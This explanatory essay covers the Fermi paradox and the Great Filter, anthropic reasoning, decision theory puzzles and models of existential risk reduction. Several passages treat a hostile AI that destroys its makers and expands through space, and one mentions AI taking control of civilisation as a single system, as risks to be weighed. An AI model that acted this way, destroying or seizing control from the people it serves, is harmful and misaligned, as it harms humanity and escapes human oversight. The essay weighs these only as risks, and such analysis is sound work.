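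The silence can indirectly lower our estimate of the risk from an expanding AI. If it makes us more confident that nothing from Earth will ever spread, we should expect less colonisation, whether by people or by a hostile AI. Grace thinks SIA makes this effect very strong, because a world where an AI is about to expand from Earth contains few other civilisations in our position. Under SSA, we should strongly doubt that such an AI is coming if the reference class includes AIs, and strongly expect one if it excludes them.

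### What if the machines are quiet?

Grace and Lewis assume we would notice an AI that had spread. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026), Sergey Ivliev questions how noticeable it would be. He imagines AI-run factories in space that mine, build and make repairs with little help from home. They could send 10-kilogram probes to other stars at 1% of the speed of light. Each probe would need about 12.5 gigawatt-hours, roughly what a square kilometre of perfectly efficient solar collectors near Earth would gather in nine hours.

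A civilisation that launched one probe a year would reach all of the roughly 10,000 star systems within 100 light years in little more than 20,000 years. If each probe then used local materials to build two or three more, there could be a million to a billion probes within a few million years. They could lie dormant for long periods and use little power. Astronomers have searched for galaxies that give off the waste heat of enormous industries and found no clear case, but that search would have missed machines like these.

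Even so, Ivliev takes the absence of any known probes as a sign that no old civilisation near us reached this stage, although few people have looked for small objects on the Moon or among the asteroids. He therefore thinks the filter comes before a civilisation can build such an industry, which he guesses humanity could do in 50 to 200 years. Garrett suggests that AI might destroy many civilisations before they reach that stage.

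Ivliev also discusses a 2026 proposal by Sergey Popov that AI advisers might talk civilisations out of expanding, if the main motives were prestige and romance. Ivliev answers that a rational AI could still want backup copies of life and knowledge around other stars. Popov's idea also requires nearly every AI to reach the same decision. The idea that civilisations expand quietly has a similar weakness, because a single AI that didn't mind being seen could make its presence visible across a galaxy.

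### When two warnings are better than one

An expanding AI that destroys us and a late filter cannot both be ahead of us, because the AI would spread from Earth and the filter would prevent that. James Miller argues in *When two existential risks are better than one* (2019) that convincing evidence for both dangers may therefore be better news than convincing evidence for only one.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Before hearing any warnings, you give a late filter a 10% chance, an expanding hostile AI a 10% chance, and safety from both an 80% chance. You then consult a panel of experts that has a 90% chance of being reliable, meaning that it warns of a danger only when the danger is real. Otherwise it is alarmist, and warns of each danger half the time, whether or not the danger is real. If the panel warns only of a late filter, your chance of being safe falls to about 17%.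 If it warns of both dangers, it must be alarmist, since the two dangers can't both be real. Its warnings are then no evidence of danger, and your chance of being safe returns to 80%.

The good news comes from discovering that one source made both mistakes. Suppose instead that two unrelated groups issue the warnings, and each has a 90% chance of warning if its danger is real and a 0.9% chance if it isn't. Your chance of safety is then about 7% after one warning and about 4% after two. Miller is right to say only that humanity should "possibly" be more optimistic.

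### Choosing which risks to work on

Ord, who helped write "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox", has estimated how likely different dangers are to cause an existential catastrophe within a century. New Space Economy lists his figures as 1 in 10 for AI, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. Even a danger that is very likely to destroy us can be a bad candidate for the Great Filter, although New Space Economy describes these as the risks that define it.

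How much each of the two rankings matters depends on how likely a late filter is. Suppose someone accepts Ord's figure for AI and assumes that any AI able to destroy us would expand through space. Leaving the silence aside, she puts the chance of a fatal physics accident this century at 1 in 100,000. She also assumes that a late filter, if there is one, will strike this century and has a 1% chance of being such an accident.

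| Chance she gives to a late filter | Risk from an expanding AI | Risk from a physics accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 1 in 50,000 |
| 20% | 8% | 1 in 500 |
| 90% | 1% | 1 in 110 |

At 20%, the probability of a physics accident is twice Ord's estimate for nuclear war, and she has good reason to spend more on checking experiments in advance. AI is still the much larger risk, and the two come close only when she is nearly certain of a late filter. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord's calculation gives her little reason to move down the table, while Grace's use of SIA would push her towards the bottom row.

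## Would any plan we choose have already failed elsewhere?

In *Future Filter Fatalism* (2012), Carl Shulman argues that a late filter would be a reason to distrust any plan we choose for averting a danger. If almost every civilisation like ours fails to colonise the stars, then civilisations almost never adopt plans that avert doom. So our adopting a plan is strong evidence that it won't work.

Shulman allows an exception for a plan that looks very good on its merits, if we are very confident that hardly anyone else has adopted it or anything as good. We could then expect the plan to work. We might have that confidence if the plan were possible for us only because of a bizarre fluke. Knowing about the Great Filter would not be enough, because many other civilisations presumably knew about it too. Shulman also grants that a plan might improve our chances while leaving us almost certain to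 fail, so his argument differs from the idle argument, which denies that effort can make any difference.

### Death in Damascus

Shulman illustrates the argument with a story told in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1978). A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then says he is coming for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo by camel, and the next day Death knocks on his door there. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt, 2019) traces versions of the tale back to at least the ninth century.

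Gibbard and Harper added an appointment book, which Death fills in weeks ahead using very reliable predictions. The man dies only if the book correctly gives the city he will be in. His choice can't change what is in the book, but it is strong evidence of what is there.

Philosophers disagree about whether evidence of this kind should affect a decision. Causal decision theorists hold that you should choose the act with the best effects, while evidential decision theorists hold that you should choose the act that would be the best news. These are usually the same act, because an act that causes something good is also good news, but they can differ when an act is a sign of something it doesn't cause.

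*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) assigns numbers to the story. A traveller values her life at $1,000, fleeing to Aleppo costs $1, and Death predicts perfectly. An evidential reasoner expects to die in either city, so she stays and saves the dollar. A causal reasoner who is 90% sure she will stay is also 90% sure that Death will be in Damascus. She therefore values staying at $100 and fleeing at $899, and leans towards fleeing. But as she becomes surer that she will flee, she also becomes surer that Death will be in Aleppo, and staying starts to look better. She can settle only when she gives staying a probability of 50.05%, because the two options then look equally good.

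Armendt thinks this wavering is harmless, because the causal reasoner gets new information each time she notices which way she is leaning, and she is right to use it. If she reaches the balance point, he advises her to just pick a city. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) finds that causal reasoning about a related puzzle also turns into a kind of mental coin toss.

The traveller might do better with a real coin. In an example by Arif Ahmed that Soares and Levinstein discuss, fleeing is free, and she can pay $1 for a coin whose fall Death can't predict. An evidential reasoner buys it because it raises her chance of survival from zero to a half. A causal reasoner values buying the coin at $499 but thinks going to at least one of the cities without it is worth $500 or more, so she keeps her dollar and dies. Soares and Levinstein count this heavily against causal decision theory.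 *Dicing with death*, a reply to Ahmed, points out that the coin helps only if it is harder for Death to predict than the traveller is. If he can't predict how her wavering will end either, she already has an even chance of surviving and gains nothing by buying the coin.

### Does Shulman's argument need evidential decision theory?

In Shulman's argument, our choice of a plan is evidence that the plan is bad, whereas the traveller's choice in Death in Damascus is evidence about where Death is. The puzzle Murder Lesion is closer to Shulman's argument. In the version Soares and Levinstein discuss, a citizen is deciding whether to shoot a despot. One person in five has a brain lesion that makes them more willing to shoot but also makes their hands shake. Of those with the lesion, 80% shoot and always miss, while 10% of those without it shoot and always hit.

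Before the citizen thinks about her own choice, she has an 80% chance of being a good shot. But two thirds of people who shoot have the lesion, so once she is sure she will shoot, her estimated chance of hitting falls to one in three. Shooting is evidence that she already had the lesion, not a cause of it.

She might not have to shoot to get this evidence. If she can feel how steady her nerve is, she already knows most of what she would learn by shooting. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains how it can make the two theories agree. Once the agent knows the common cause of her act and the outcome, the act gives her no further evidence about the outcome. The theories can still disagree if a predictor knows more about how she decides than she does. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) examines the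 harder case of unstable decisions.

We are in much the same position as the citizen who can feel her own nerve. Before adopting a plan, we can ask how appealing it would look to civilisations that face our problems and reason as we do. If it would look very appealing, many of them probably tried it, and the fact that we see no sign of them is a reason to think it failed. This is an ordinary inference about how well a plan works, and a causal reasoner should make it too. Most of the evidence against the plan comes from this inference, and going on to adopt the plan adds little. Someone who thinks every share of civilisations adopting it is equally likely should raise her average estimate of that share from a half to two thirds on learning that we have adopted it.

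The choice of theory matters more for another proposal. In *"Cheating Death in Damascus" Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, Turchin and Yampolskiy report Paul Almond's suggestion that humanity commit to staying invisible from space. If we do this, other civilisations at our stage probably did the same, so the sky is silent because they are hiding and not because they are dead. On evidential reasoning, that is excellent news. But hiding doesn't protect us from anything that might destroy us, and it can't change what happened to anyone else. The philosopher David Lewis, whom Soares and Levinstein quote, called this sort of thing "an irrational policy of managing the news". Turchin and Yampolskiy instead regard Almond's idea as a correct use of a variant of updateless decision theory, in which you choose as if for everyone in your position.

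### How tightly does the silence limit a plan?

Shulman gives no figures, but a simple model shows when his argument is strong. Let *N* be the number of civilisations that reached our stage early enough for us to have seen the results. Each has a chance *s* of trying a particular plan and, if it tries, a chance *e* of spreading visibly, so its chance of doing both is *se*. If the civilisations' fates are independent, the chance that none does both is (1 − *se*)^*N*, which is close to exp(−*Nse*), meaning 2.718 raised to the power −*Nse*.

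This chance falls below 5% when *Nse* exceeds about 3. If we rule out values of *e* that make the silence that unlikely, *e* can be at most about 3 ÷ *Ns*.

| Civilisations at our stage (*N*) | Share trying the plan (*s*) | Expected number that tried it | Highest *e* that fits the silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 500 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 10 | 30% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 | No limit |
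| 10 trillion | 0.001 | 10 billion | 3 in 10 billion |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | No limit |

If there have been a thousand civilisations, the silence makes a plan that half of them tried look nearly hopeless. But if each had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of trying a plan, that plan could be certain to work and we might still see silence, because there would be a 37% chance that nobody had tried it. With ten trillion civilisations, the silence counts against any plan that isn't almost unique to us.

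If *N* is close to 1, the argument no longer applies. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* gives this a substantial probability, and a person who takes that seriously should lose much less confidence in a good plan. For example, someone might think it equally likely that we are alone or that there were a thousand other civilisations, half of which would have tried our plan. Judging the plan on its merits, she is 90% confident that it gives a civilisation a 10% chance of success. She assigns the remaining 10% to the possibility that no plan can succeed.

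If a thousand others existed and the plan was any good, the chance of an empty sky would be about 5 in 10²³. The empty sky therefore rules out that combination and leaves the other three. Her confidence in the plan falls only from 90% to 82%, while her belief that we are alone rises from 50% to 91%, because if the plan is good, an empty sky is evidence that nobody else was there to try it.

That result depends on how she treats her own existence. If she uses the self-indication assumption, she gives the crowded universe a thousand times the starting weight because it contains a thousand times as many civilisations like ours. Her confidence in the plan then drops to about 1%. Shulman's argument should be forceful to anyone who accepts Grace's argument for a late filter, and much less worrying to those who reject it.

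The limit also applies only to getting past the whole filter. A plan can work as intended and the civilisation can still die of something else. Suppose engineered pandemics stop 90% of civilisations and an unknown later danger stops 99.9% of the rest. If half of a thousand civilisations adopt a programme that eliminates the pandemic danger, each adopter's chance of success rises tenfold, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, but there is still a 58% chance that none of the thousand gets through. An empty sky therefore wouldn't show that preventing pandemics doesn't work.

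### Looking for an untried route

*New Approaches on What the Fermi Paradox Means for the Future* (2020) summarises a lecture in which the economist James Miller compared humanity to someone about to climb a mountain who believes everyone who tried before has died. A sensible climber would at least wonder which route the others took.

In *The Fermi paradox, Bayes' rule, and existential risk management* (2017), which Turchin and Yampolskiy quote at length, Miller and Felton argue that the plans most likely to have been popular elsewhere are those that cost little, have few side effects and seem likely to succeed. They conclude that, since the Great Filter stopped whoever tried these plans, we should lower our estimate of how well the plans work and shift some effort away from such "low hanging fruit".

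Miller and Felton also advise using knowledge that earlier civilisations couldn't have had. The universe changes as it ages, so some things may be observable today that weren't a billion years ago. Their example is dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion of the universe. If a civilisation like ours could not have detected it back then, they say, we should put extra resources into finding out whether it offers an escape. They also want astronomers to look for planets wrecked by physics experiments.

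In the model above, late knowledge helps by making *s* small. A plan open to all of a thousand civilisations can have at most a 0.3% chance of success, but one open only to the latest 1% could have a 30% chance. If there were ten trillion civilisations, though, the latest 1% would still number 100 billion. Knowledge of dark energy also seems unlikely to help anyone prevent a war or an epidemic. The search for wrecked planets has a clearer use, because finding even one would point to a particular danger to avoid.

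Miller and Felton extend this reasoning to AI, arguing that the silence should make us slightly more willing to try building a self-improving AI. An attempt that went badly wrong could produce a machine that expanded across the universe, and we see no such machines, so perhaps few civilisations have tried. But even if the plan may be unusual, that doesn't make it good, since such a machine would get past the filter without saving anybody.

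### Leaving the choice to chance

Sometimes opposite plans both look dangerous. Hanson worries about too little world government about as much as too much, and says in *Two Types of Future Filters* that he doesn't know whether more or less would be safer. Turchin and Yampolskiy see the whole late-filter problem this way. Perhaps AI always destroys its makers, or perhaps civilisations die because they refuse to build it and then can't control other technologies. If we are typical, the civilisations that died also thought carefully and reached the same conclusion we will.

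Turchin and Yampolskiy propose copying the traveller who buys the coin. Humanity would use a quantum random number generator to decide, for instance, whether to give up nanotechnology, synthetic biology or high-energy physics, or whether to develop quickly or slowly. It would do this only once, so that interest groups couldn't keep asking for another draw. The whole world would have to abide by the result, which they admit is far beyond present politics.

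They also argue that if randomising saved one civilisation in ten, and a hundred had reached our stage, we should see about ten survivors. We see none, so they conclude that randomising can't save many more than one in a hundred. They therefore suggest about seven random yes-or-no choices, which give 128 possible combinations. If only one of these is safe, our chance of survival is about 1%, which they call very small but better than nothing.

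The calculation assumes that the other hundred civilisations randomised too. If hardly any of them did, the silence is almost no evidence of how well randomising works. Adding coin tosses doesn't make anyone safer either. If survival depends on a single yes-or-no choice, one toss gives an even chance, and six more about other matters can only add ways to go wrong.

If one simple choice were enough, some civilisations would probably have made it by accident. Suppose a civilisation can get past the filter by giving up one technology, and each has a 1% chance of never developing it, whether because of religion, poverty or a shortage of some metal. The chance that none of a thousand civilisations skipped it is about 1 in 23,000. Differences in biology and politics have already led civilisations to try many of the options that a random number generator would pick.

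Our situation also differs from the Damascus story because we have no guarantee that any of the 128 combinations is safe. Death can be in only one city, so the other is always safe and the coin gives the traveller an even chance. If the filter is a physical limit on travel between the stars, all 128 combinations fail.

Turchin and Yampolskiy themselves also worry that randomising could be the filter. If a hundred civilisations notice the silence and each draws one of the 128 combinations, there is a 46% chance that none survives, even if an obvious plan that nobody tried would have saved half of them. Later civilisations would find no sign of the earlier ones, conclude that sensible plans don't work, and choose at random too.

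To break this cycle, Turchin and Yampolskiy propose that each civilisation first toss a coin, randomising on heads and following the plan that looks best on tails. About half of all civilisations would then try the best plan. But for a single civilisation with a settled view of the odds, the extra toss only gives it the average of the two options' chances of success, so it would do better to choose the option with the higher chance.

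An example by Vladimir Slepnev shows how randomising can raise the chance that at least one member of a group succeeds. A student has to guess which fruit an examiner is thinking of, and knows that an equally clever student went first and failed. The first student probably said "apple", so the second should say something else. Now suppose that neither student knows who goes first, and that the examiner is thinking of an apple with 60% probability and a banana with 40%. If both say "apple", the chance that at least one passes is 60%. If each says "apple" with 60% probability and "banana" with 40%, that chance rises to 76%.

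A commenter on the forum version of *“Cheating Death in Damascus” Solution to the Fermi Paradox* at first objected that some single answer must always be best, then withdrew the objection for students who don't know their place in the order. If they did know, the first could say "apple" and the second "banana", and one of them would certainly pass. Civilisations can't exchange information, but Turchin and Yampolskiy suggest that they could use the age of the universe as a rough substitute for their place in the order and try a different plan in each era.

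### What counts as the same plan?

All of these proposals depend on how we describe a plan. Almost every civilisation has presumably tried "being careful", so the limit on that plan is severe. Perhaps none has tried sealing ten thousand people under the Antarctic ice for two centuries, in which case there is no limit on that plan. We could make any plan unique by adding enough detail, just as people can choose a reference class to get the doomsday conclusion they want.

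A difference between our plan and the others matters only if there is some reason to think it affects the result. Painting the shelter green would make it unusual but no more likely to work. If earlier shelters failed because they ran out of food after fifty years, stocking ours for two hundred would be a difference that matters. Since we don't know why anyone else failed, or whether anyone else existed, we have to rely on ordinary engineering to judge which differences matter.

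Whether we are typical raises a similar difficulty. Shulman assumes that awareness of the Great Filter is common. *The Great Filter isn't magic either* raises the question of whether powerful people on Earth take the argument seriously. If they don't, leaders elsewhere may not either, and a civilisation whose leaders acted on it would be unusual. If we persuaded our leaders, that would be some evidence that persuasion is easy, and so that others managed it too. But if it took a long and difficult campaign, that would be evidence that few others got so far.

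The same piece notes that 20 bits of information can overcome odds of a million to one. Twenty independent findings, each twice as likely if a plan works as if it doesn't, would bring million-to-one odds against it back to even. That is encouraging for a plan with a modest record of failure. But if we were certain that 500 civilisations had tried a plan thought to have a 10% chance of success, it would take about 76 such findings to offset the evidence of an empty sky. Long before collecting that many, we should start to doubt that 500 such civilisations ever existed.

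### The price of being different

Avoiding obvious plans has a large downside if there is no late filter. In that case nobody has tried them and failed, and they may be obvious because they are good. For example, an obvious plan might have a 60% chance of success without a late filter and a 0.1% chance with one. A strange plan might have a 20% chance without a late filter and a 1% chance with one.

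| Probability of a late filter | Chance of success with the obvious plan | Chance of success with the strange plan |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54% | 18% |
| 90% | 6.1% | 2.9% |
| 99% | 0.7% | 1.2% |

The strange plan is ten times as good as the obvious one against a late filter, but it is the better choice only for someone who is at least 98% sure that a late filter exists. The obvious plan does so much better without a late filter that even a small chance of there being none is enough to favor it.

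Turchin and Yampolskiy accept that the case for randomising depends on how likely a late filter is, and suggest that finding life on Mars or planets with oxygen-rich atmospheres would help us judge this. They call their proposal "plan D", to be used only if other plans have failed or are already far enough along. Those plans include safe AI, refuges for survivors and a store of data about humanity on the Moon. Miller and Felton's advice is easier to act on because it involves shifting effort rather than gambling everything. A government that already pays for vaccines and arms control can also look for wrecked planets without cancelling its vaccine programme.

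## Does a worse outlook raise or lower the value of reducing risk?

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that a higher risk of existential catastrophe often doesn't make reducing that risk more valuable, though it seems natural that it would. His reason is that surviving one dangerous century is worth less if another follows it.

Thorstad is answering people who believe both that existential risk is high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable, far more so than reducing poverty or disease. Ord, for example, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. Thorstad uses 20% per century as his example of a high risk. He doesn't dispute his opponents' ethics or their use of expected value, because he wants to show that the two beliefs fit badly together even under those assumptions.

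### When every century is equally dangerous

Thorstad builds on a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, which he first extended in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022). Each century that humanity survives is worth *v*. Every century brings the same risk of extinction, *r*, and nothing after extinction has any value. The chance of surviving *i* centuries is (1 − *r*)^*i*, so the expected value of the future is:

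*v*[(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + …] = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose we can cut this century's risk by a fraction *f*, without changing the risk in any later century.

1. The chance of surviving this century rises from 1 − *r* to 1 − *r* + *fr*, a gain of *fr*.
2. If we survive, we have this century, worth *v*, and the same outlook as before, worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. Together they are worth *v*/*r*.
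3. The cut therefore adds *fr* × *v*/*r*, which is *fv*.

In this calculation, the value of cutting risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how high the risk is. Halving it from 20% to 10% is worth exactly as much as halving it from 2% to 1%, because a worse outlook gives us more risk to remove but less future to save. Even removing this century's risk entirely would be worth only one extra century, which is a great deal but not astronomical. A project that cut the risk by one trillionth would be worth a trillionth of a century, and Thorstad suggests that lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

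A worse outlook lowers the value of reducing risk by a given number of percentage points. Reducing the risk by one point adds 0.05*v* when the risk is 20% and 0.5*v* when it is 2%.

Later centuries may be worth more than this one, since they could contain more people with better lives. Thorstad therefore also considers cases where a century's value grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, or to the square or cube of that number. The cube suits a civilisation that spreads through space in all directions, because the volume it occupies grows with the cube of time. The table shows what a one-tenth cut in this century's risk is worth.

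| How the value of a century grows | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays the same | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| With the number of centuries | 0.5*v* | 5*v* | 50*v* |
| With the square | 4.5*v* | 495*v* | 49,950*v* |
| With the cube | 60.5*v* | 73,505*v* | 75 million *v* |

Growth makes every reduction in risk more valuable, but the increase is far larger on an optimistic view of risk than on a pessimistic one. A civilisation that faces a 20% risk each century has only an 11% chance of lasting ten centuries, so it probably won't survive long enough to benefit much from growth. Thorstad also thinks the values in the bottom row are too high, because they are calculated as if expansion starts at once, while demographers expect the human population to shrink.

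Lasting safety measures don't support the pessimist's case either, unless they are extremely effective. If the risk is 20% per century, permanently cutting it by a tenth, to 18%, would be worth five ninths of a century, while permanently cutting it by nine tenths, to 2%, would be worth 45 centuries.

### When the danger passes

Reducing risk this century is worth far more if the risk falls later. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 1 in 10,000 in every century after that. Surviving this century is then worth *v* ÷ 0.0001, or 10,000*v*. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth raises our chance of surviving the century by two percentage points, so the cut is worth 200*v*, which is 2,000 times as much as when the risk stays at 20%.

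Reducing this century's risk is now worth more if that risk is higher, but less if the risk in later centuries is higher. A one-tenth cut is worth 400*v* if this century's risk is 40% and only 20*v* if it is 2%. If the later risk is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000, the original 200*v* falls to 2*v*.

The astronomer Carl Sagan used the term "time of perils" for the dangerous period that a young technological civilisation must survive. According to the time of perils hypothesis, risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if we survive this period. Thorstad's formula shows how much the value of reducing risk depends on how long the period lasts and how high the risk is afterwards. Each entry below gives the value of cutting this century's risk by one-tenth.

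| Centuries at 20% risk | Later risk of 1 in 100 | Later risk of 1 in 1,000 | Later risk of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2*v* | 20*v* | 200*v* |
| 2 | 1.6*v* | 16*v* | 160*v* |
| 5 | 0.9*v* | 8.3*v* | 82*v* |
| 10 | 0.4*v* | 2.8*v* | 27*v* |
| 20 | 0.1*v* | 0.4*v* | 3*v* |
| 50 | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |

*High risk, low reward* compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. One faces this risk only for a weekend and can expect a long life if she survives, so she should do a great deal to improve her odds. The other faces it for a year and will almost certainly die before the year ends, so she might do better to enjoy the days she has.

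When the danger lasts several centuries, the value of a one-tenth cut rises and then falls as the risk increases. If the danger lasts five centuries and the risk afterward is 1 in 10,000 per century, the cut is worth about 41*v* at a risk of 5% per century, 82*v* at 20% and 31*v* at 50%.

### Reasons to expect safety, and doubts about them

Anyone who argues for astronomical value therefore needs a reason to think that the risk will soon fall sharply. Pessimists have to explain why it would, because they usually blame the present danger on powerful new technology, and future technology will be even more powerful.

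Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wise enough to reduce the risk. Sagan writes that "we have become powerful without becoming commensurately wise", and Ord thinks humanity may grow out of its infancy by acquiring virtues such as patience, prudence and unity. Thorstad objects that neither explains why wisdom should grow so quickly or how it would cut the risk so much. China and India each contain more than 15% of the world's people, so uniting the world under one government would multiply the number of people that either country's leaders care about by less than seven, whereas cutting the risk from 20% to 1 in 10,000 means reducing it by a factor of 2,000. He also doubts that voters would accept a government much more patient than they are.

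In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, society divides its workers between producing goods, which adds to the risk, and producing safety, which reduces it. As people become richer, extra goods matter less to them and they have more to lose, so the best policy shifts workers into safety. The risk may rise for some centuries, but it then falls towards zero. A commenter on the forum version of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* makes a simpler version of the argument, that people will spend more on not dying as they become richer and smarter.

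Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but he has several doubts. In the model, the risk comes from consumption, whereas pessimists mostly fear new technology such as engineered diseases and AI. Safety research can also create danger, since a machine that can push an asteroid away from Earth could push one towards it. And the model describes what an ideally run society would do, but real countries each prefer to let others pay for the world's safety.

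Sagan and the astronomer Milan Ćirković see settling space as a way to reduce risk, because a civilisation on many planets could survive the loss of one. Thorstad replies that this mainly helps against natural disasters. Ord puts the natural risk over the next century at about 1 in 10,000, so removing all of it would barely change a total risk of one in six. A plague or a hostile AI that could kill everyone on Earth could probably reach Mars too. Thorstad grants that colonies many light years apart might be safe from each other's disasters, but founding them would take millennia. In the table, even one millennium at 20% risk per century removes most of the value.

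In 2022 Thorstad called the time of perils hypothesis probably false. In the published paper he says, more cautiously, that it lacks good support. In both versions he sets aside the argument that AI might end the dangerous period by giving control of civilisation to a single system that could manage every other risk. This is a large omission, because many of his opponents expect AI to determine whether the dangerous period ends.

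*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, gives this possibility more weight. It also argues that a constant risk is a poor model of some dangers. We may be exposed to the risk of nuclear war for as long as the weapons exist, but we might face the arrival of superintelligent AI only once. If we survived it, much of that danger would be over, and if such an AI turned out to be impossible, there would never have been any danger from it.

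The reply also points out how extreme a constant annual risk becomes over long periods. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. At that rate, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving a century but less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the true rate is at most a tenth as high. Someone who finds rates of 0.1% and 0.01% equally credible should put the chance of surviving 10,000 years at about 18%, almost all of which comes from the lower rate.

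This uncertainty weakens Thorstad's argument less than it seems to. In his basic model, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.1*v* at any constant rate, so someone who doesn't know the rate would value the cut the same. To value it more highly, a pessimist needs to think there is some chance that the risk will fall. *Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure our long-term survival. If there is a 5% chance that the risk falls to 1 in 10,000 per century after this one, and otherwise it stays at 20%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 10*v*, a hundred times its value under constant risk.

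When a commenter asked why the figure should be 5% rather than 0.5% or 50%, the reply's author called it a subjective judgement. At 0.5%, the cut would still be worth about 1.1*v*. Thorstad has shown that the high value of reducing risk comes almost entirely from the chance of lasting safety, but not that this chance is small enough to ignore. It is still fair to ask how much to rely on such loosely supported probabilities.

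### The shape of a late filter

A late filter need not strike all at once, and how the danger is spread over time makes an enormous difference in Thorstad's model.

Suppose a filter lets through only one civilisation in ten trillion, and those that pass then face a risk of 1 in 10,000 per century. If all the danger falls in this century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 1,000*v*. If the danger is instead spread over ten centuries, with a risk of about 95% in each, the same cut is worth only 0.1*v*, because we would almost certainly die in one of the other nine. We could not tell from the silence of the sky which case we were in.

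The first figure is also much less encouraging than it looks. When failure is almost certain, cutting its probability by a tenth means raising the chance of success from one in ten trillion to one in ten. If many civilisations had tried a plan that good, we would expect to see the results. A more believable plan might raise the chance of success by a tenth, from 1 to 1.1 in ten trillion. With the future beyond the filter worth 10,000*v*, that would add only a ten-billionth of *v*.

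For the plan to add even 0.1*v*, the future beyond the filter would have to be worth ten trillion centuries like ours. A civilisation that occupied a billion planets for a billion years could be worth more than that, so the plan might still be worthwhile, but its value would come from a tiny change in the probability of a vast reward.

If the filter is that interstellar travel is infeasible, it need not add any danger, and the risk in each century could be low.

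### Is a late filter bad news?

These calculations all concern a single civilisation. But if the filter is late, many civilisations reach our stage, and those that reason as we do will probably make the same choices. Wei Dai argues in *Late Great Filter Is Not Bad News* (2010) that this should change how we think about the filter.

Dai imagines a perfect predictor called Omega, who hid a doomsday device in the solar system a million years ago and then tossed a fair coin. If it landed tails, Omega did nothing. If it landed heads, Omega predicted whether you would press a certain button today. If you were going to press it, Omega set the device to destroy the Earth just after you did. If you weren't, Omega set it to destroy the Earth immediately, a million years ago.

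Dai says you should press the button, because you can't change the chance of heads, and being someone who presses gives the Earth an extra million years if the coin landed heads. Yet pressing it feels crazy. Someone who is certain not to press can infer from still being alive that the coin landed tails, while someone about to press has an even chance of dying immediately. Dai thinks the same feeling misleads us about the Great Filter. Seen from outside, a universe with a late filter contains more life. If we could choose when the filter strikes, we ought to choose late, so it makes no sense to treat a late filter as worse news than an early one.

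Hanson replied that a late filter is good "from a God-view". But he said that because we already know we exist and have passed every earlier filter, learning that the biggest one lies ahead is "discouraging, if useful". He mostly wants information that will help him and his descendants now, and what he might have preferred before the universe began is irrelevant to that. A commenter sharpened the objection by arguing that although we should prefer a late coin toss to an early one, we should prefer an early toss we have already won to a late one we might lose.

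That seems right about the news. Dai's example shows that it is better for a given danger to strike late, but evidence for an early filter is evidence that we have already survived the danger. Dai conceded part of this, writing that he didn't really know why people call anything good or bad news, and so might be wrong to say that a late filter isn't bad news.

Dai's point about choosing doesn't depend on whether we call the news good or bad. Suppose the filter is equally likely to be early, leaving one civilisation at our stage, or late, leaving a thousand. Each civilisation must decide whether to spend money on defences that help only against a late filter. If they all decide alike, buying the defences wastes one civilisation's money if the filter is early and helps a thousand civilisations if it is late. Dai concludes that Hanson's advice to prepare for a late filter is justified, because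 it does more good across all the civilisations where people like us face this choice.

### Choosing for everyone in our position

Dai is using updateless decision theory, in which you choose as if deciding for everyone in your position across all the worlds you might be in. In 2011 Stuart Armstrong applied the same approach to puzzles about observers and called it anthropic decision theory. In it, you ask which choice would have the best results if everyone in your position made it, rather than how likely it is that you are in a given world.

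For example, suppose a fair coin toss creates one person if it lands heads and ten identical people if it lands tails. Each person can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails, and they will all make the same decision. If they care about their total winnings, they should pay up to 91 cents each, because tails brings ten winning tickets and heads only one losing ticket. If they care about their average winnings, they should pay at most 50 cents each.

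The self-indication assumption (SIA) gives more weight to worlds with more people in your situation, so under it the probability of tails would be ten in eleven, or 91%. People who care about the total therefore bet exactly as if they accepted SIA, even though they never raise their probability of tails above a half, so the disagreement about probability becomes one about values.

A world's weight in our decisions depends on how many people in it are in our position and how much each of them can achieve. In arguing for defences, Dai counts the thousand civilisations but leaves out how little each could hope to achieve if the filter is late.

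### When numbers and stakes cancel

Finnveden noticed in 2019 that the lower chance of spreading under a late filter is roughly cancelled by the larger number of civilisations that reach our stage. With an early filter, one civilisation might reach our stage and have a 50% chance of spreading. With a late filter, 500 might reach it, each with a 0.1% chance. If every civilisation in our position adopts a policy that improves its chance by a tenth, the expected number that spread rises from 0.5 to 0.55 in both cases.

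| | Early filter | Late filter |
|---|---|---|
| Civilisations in our position | 1 | 500 |
| Chance that each one spreads | 50% | 0.1% |
| Expected number that spread | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance for each with the policy | 55% | 0.11% |
| Expected number that spread with the policy | 0.55 | 0.55 |

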